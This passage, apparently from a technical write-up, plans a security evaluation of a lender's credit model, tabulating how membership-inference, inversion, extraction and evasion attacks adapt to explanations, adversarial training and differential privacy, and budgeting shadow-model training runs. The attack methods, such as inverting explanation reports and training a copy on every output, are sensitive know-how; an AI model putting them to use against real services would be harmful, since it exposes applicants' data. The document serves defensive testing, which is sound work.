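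| SHAP reports and counterfactuals | Add the attributions and the distance to the counterfactual | Learn to invert reports from invented applicants | Copy trained on every output | Start from the counterfactual |
| Adversarial training | Shadow models trained the same way, tested on altered records too | Repeat the guess on the new model | Repeat with the same queries | Include changes larger than the training budget |
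| Differential privacy | Shadow models trained the same way | Repeat the guess on the new model | Repeat with the same queries | Rely on label-only attacks and a substitute model |
| All three | One attack that uses every signal above | Relearn the inversion on this model's reports | Copy trained on every output | The strongest of these, plus attacks prepared on the copy |

Turning explanations, adversarial training and differential privacy each on or off gives eight versions of the model, and running four attacks on each version gives 32 results. The table leaves out the three versions that combine exactly two of the three, but the lender needs those to calculate the interactions. Every version should use the same split of customers into members and non-members, and each should be trained several times because random variation could easily hide a 1-point difference.

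The amount of computation depends mostly on the number of shadow models. Explanations don't require retraining, so there are only four ways to train, and 64 shadow models for each comes to 256 training runs. That is manageable for a model that uses a few dozen financial attributes. A lender with a much larger model could start by testing membership inference on the robust model, with and without explanations, and evasion on the private model. It would also have to repeat the affected tests whenever it changed what the service returns, for example by adding a second counterfactual to each refusal.
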